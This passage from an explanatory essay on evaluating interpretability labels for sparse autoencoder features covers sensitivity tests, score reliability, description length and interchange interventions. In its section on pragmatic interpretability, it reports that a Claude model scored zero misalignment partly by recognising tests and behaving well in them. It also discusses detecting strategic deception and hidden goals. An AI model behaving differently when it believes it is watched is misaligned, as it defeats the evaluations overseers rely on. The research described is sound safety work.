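Real features have this problem too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that a public database had labelled "web development instructions". Texts written to match that label didn't activate the feature at all, but texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 extracts that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar texts, and measured how many of the new texts activated the feature. Among 1,347 features of a Gemma 2 model whose labels had scored at least 0.9 for prediction, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation of the extracts doesn't explain these failures, because human raters who didn't know where each text came from judged 79 per cent of the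 texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of those that did activate it.

These features may follow a narrower rule that the raters couldn't see. Or the SAE may have left gaps, as when a feature for words starting with L doesn't activate on "lion". Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower on average in SAEs with larger dictionaries, so at least part of the problem probably comes from the SAE and not the model's own categories.

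Labels can also be too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the examples that activated a feature most strongly often missed weaker ones, while labels based on the full range of activations were sometimes too broad. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction. For 89 per cent of the SAE features they tested, at least one of eight attempts activated the feature. But the texts for a feature tended to be alike, and labels based on them fitted only 38 per cent of other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71 per cent for labels based on ordinary text.

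Generated examples still have an advantage for machine-only concepts. De Schamphelaere and colleagues point out that a description is limited to concepts the describer has words for, while an example only has to be an instance of the concept. Anyone can also run a generated example through the original model to check whether it activates the direction.

### How reliable are prediction scores?

A feature's score may depend on which passages the researchers happened to use. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability on a scale where 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, and values near or below 0 mean that practically none does. These are their results for the language model Apertus-8B:

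| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Random sample of active passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection scores were fairly stable when a different model wrote the label, but they changed almost completely with a new random sample of passages. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human ratings in the earlier study, was unreliable even when only the wording changed. Low reliability across collections of text is harder to interpret, because a feature may be easier to predict in one kind of text than another.

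Averages over many features were much steadier than scores for individual features, so a high average is reasonable evidence about a set of labels. One high score is weak evidence that a particular label, such as "deception", is right, so researchers need to repeat the test with new passages before relying on it.

### Description length

Another way to judge a label is to measure how much it shortens a record of the feature's activity. Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver, who already has the 10,000 passages from the earlier example, which ones activate the feature. Without a label, an efficient code needs about 808 bits. If the receiver can work out which 480 passages the label fits, the sender only has to specify which 80 of those are active and which 20 of the other 9,520 are. That takes about 519 bits.

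The label saves 289 bits, but the sender has to transmit the label too. At 8 bits per character, a 36-character label would take 288 bits, canceling almost all the saving. With ten million similar passages, the saving would be a thousand times greater, but the label would still take only 288 bits. A label that matched the feature exactly would save all 808 bits per 10,000 passages. A partly correct label therefore gets some credit, and a label closer to the feature's real rule gets more.

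Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same principle to SAEs. They estimate the length of the code for one activation vector as at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each feature's value, and D is the size of the dictionary. Identifying each active feature takes log₂ D bits. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 features, 65 active at once, and 7 bits per value, the total is about 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 of the layer's activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

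At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 words or word fragments. Only one entry would be active for each text, but specifying it would take about 1,999 bits, bringing the total to about 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplied B, which is 7, by log₂ D, which is about 1,999, instead of adding them.) The SAE's description is still shorter, though Ayonrinde and colleagues admit that the comparison is slightly unfair, because an SAE loses some information and the other two methods don't.

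Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs on pictures of handwritten digits. The dictionary that gave the shortest description had features resembling pen strokes, which many digits share. Sparser dictionaries had features resembling whole digits, while denser ones had small fragments. They add that short descriptions aren't enough for interpretability, because people must also be able to understand each feature separately.

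Description length can discourage compound features such as "blue square", which the usual sparsity penalty encourages. Suppose 10 per cent of pictures contain something blue and 10 per cent contain a square, independently, so that 1 per cent contain both. Recording "blue" and "square" separately takes about 0.94 bits per picture, slightly less than the 0.95 needed to use three features for blue alone, square alone and both together. But if 9 per cent of pictures contain both, and each still appears in 10 per cent, the three features take only 0.60 bits. The best set of features can change with the pictures even if the network stays the same. The shortest description of activations on one dataset may therefore reflect the dataset as much as the network's own categories.

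### Interchange interventions

Suppose a network adds three numbers and always gets the answer right. A researcher believes it starts by adding the first two numbers and stores their total in a particular unit. They can test this with an interchange intervention, in which they copy an activation from one run into another.

To test what one unit stores in a network that adds three numbers, researchers run the network on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 4, 5 and 7. They then repeat the first run, replacing the unit's value with its value from the second. If the unit stores the total of the first two numbers, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If it stores the total of the last two, the output should be 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, and if it stores only the first number, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The network's ordinary answers don't show which hypothesis is right, because they would be correct under all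 three. The researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and count how often the output matches each prediction.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach as part of a theory called causal abstraction. In this theory, an explanation is a simple causal model whose variables correspond to parts of the network. Changing a variable should have the same effect as changing the matching part. This is a stricter test than checking whether the explanation and the network give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching answers "behavioural faithfulness", and use "explanatory faithfulness" when the intermediate steps match too.

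A successful interchange shows that the activation had the predicted effect on the inputs tested, but the same effect may also fit a rival explanation, as with the shuffling networks. A failed interchange isn't conclusive either, because another part of the network may hold a copy of the information.

### When the tests disagree

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that makes the model produce words related to reputation. They found no simple description of the text that activates it, and its detection score was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A researcher who relied on detection would discard the feature as uninterpretable, although its effect on the output is easy to describe, like that of the "John" neuron.

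"Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models" proposes intervention scoring for features that are hard to label from the text that activates them. The test increases a feature's activation while the model writes, then measures whether the resulting text makes the proposed label easier for another model to guess. In one layer of Gemma 2, features with low fuzzing scores, meaning their labels poorly predicted which tokens activated them, tended to do slightly better on this test.

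If nobody can describe what a feature does or what text activates it, there is no label for prediction scoring to test, even when interventions show that the model uses the feature. Discarding such a feature would be a mistake, because it could still affect decisions that people care about.

The opposite conflict occurs when people can describe information that the model doesn't use. Probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, but erasing the boundary information didn't make BERT worse at predicting unmasked words. In that task, the boundaries met Harding's condition for information but not the one for use, so they would explain BERT's predictions poorly even if people understood the label clearly.

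### Does the right standard depend on the purpose?

How strong the evidence must be depends partly on what the interpretation is for. In Harding's account, the threshold for calling something a representation depends on the researcher's interests.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has adopted a practical version of this view. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team had turned away from reverse-engineering whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of the change, recommends judging work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen to stand in for a larger goal.

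The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero on existing tests because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction was useful even though no one had shown that it exactly matches the human concept.

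The team's experience with SAEs also influenced its decision. It had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed activations, but found it hard to tell how much a given improvement mattered. When it tried practical tasks, it predicted that probes built on SAE features would transfer better to new kinds of data, but they mostly did not. It still considers SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

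A critic in the forum discussion *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this approach favours methods that score well over methods that produce understanding. Interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside the model, so researchers may abandon a method that improves understanding but does worse on the chosen task.

A more serious problem is that success on known tasks doesn't show what will happen on new ones. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real strategic deception. The team advises researchers to look for ways a proxy might differ from the real goal and to test on different kinds of data. It adds that a proxy task can measure understanding directly, for instance when researchers have to find a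 goal that someone else has hidden in a model.

The pragmatic approach is therefore reasonable when people will use a method under conditions close to those of the test. It is riskier for detecting deception in future models, because unfamiliar cases matter most there.

### Separating a shared rule from a misread one

Only cases on which two rules give different answers can show which of them a model follows. For the feature labelled "references to coffee", four kinds of text are enough to illustrate this:

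| Text | Refers to coffee | Contains "coff" |
|---|---|---|
| "a cup of coffee" | Yes | Yes |
| "a double espresso" | Yes | No |
| "they lowered the coffin" | No | Yes |
| "a glass of water" | No | No |

The passages that activate the feature most strongly will often be like the cup of coffee, and random inactive passages will nearly all be like the glass of water. Neither kind of passage can distinguish the two rules, so a label can get a high prediction score without any evidence that the model shares our concept. If the feature is active on "espresso" and inactive on "coffin", that supports the shared-rule account, while the reverse supports the consistent-but-misunderstood account. If both words activate the feature, the researcher needs a new hypothesis and fresh texts to test it on.

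Interchange interventions can also distinguish between the accounts if researchers choose inputs for which the rules predict different outputs. Suppose researchers take the activation thought to represent volume from a run on a pile 1 foot square and 6 feet high, and copy it into a run on a pile that covers 3 square feet and is 2 feet high. Both piles have a volume of 6 cubic feet, so the price should stay the same if the activation represents volume. If it represents area, the price should fall from 6 coins to 2.

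A category has more support if people can learn it from examples, if it is absent from random networks, and if it recurs in separately trained ones. None of these results shows that the category's label is right. The area rule in the wood network could pass all three tests while researchers still called it volume.

Researchers can also check whether they have misread a feature's rule without having a rival rule in mind. In the example with 10,000 passages, they could compare the 400 that fit the label but don't activate the feature with the 80 that activate it. If the 80 all mention Dart and the 400 discuss other programming languages, the feature may respond only to Dart, which the researchers can test on new passages. If no difference predicts which new passages will activate the feature, they may still be missing the rule, or the feature may not have a stable one.
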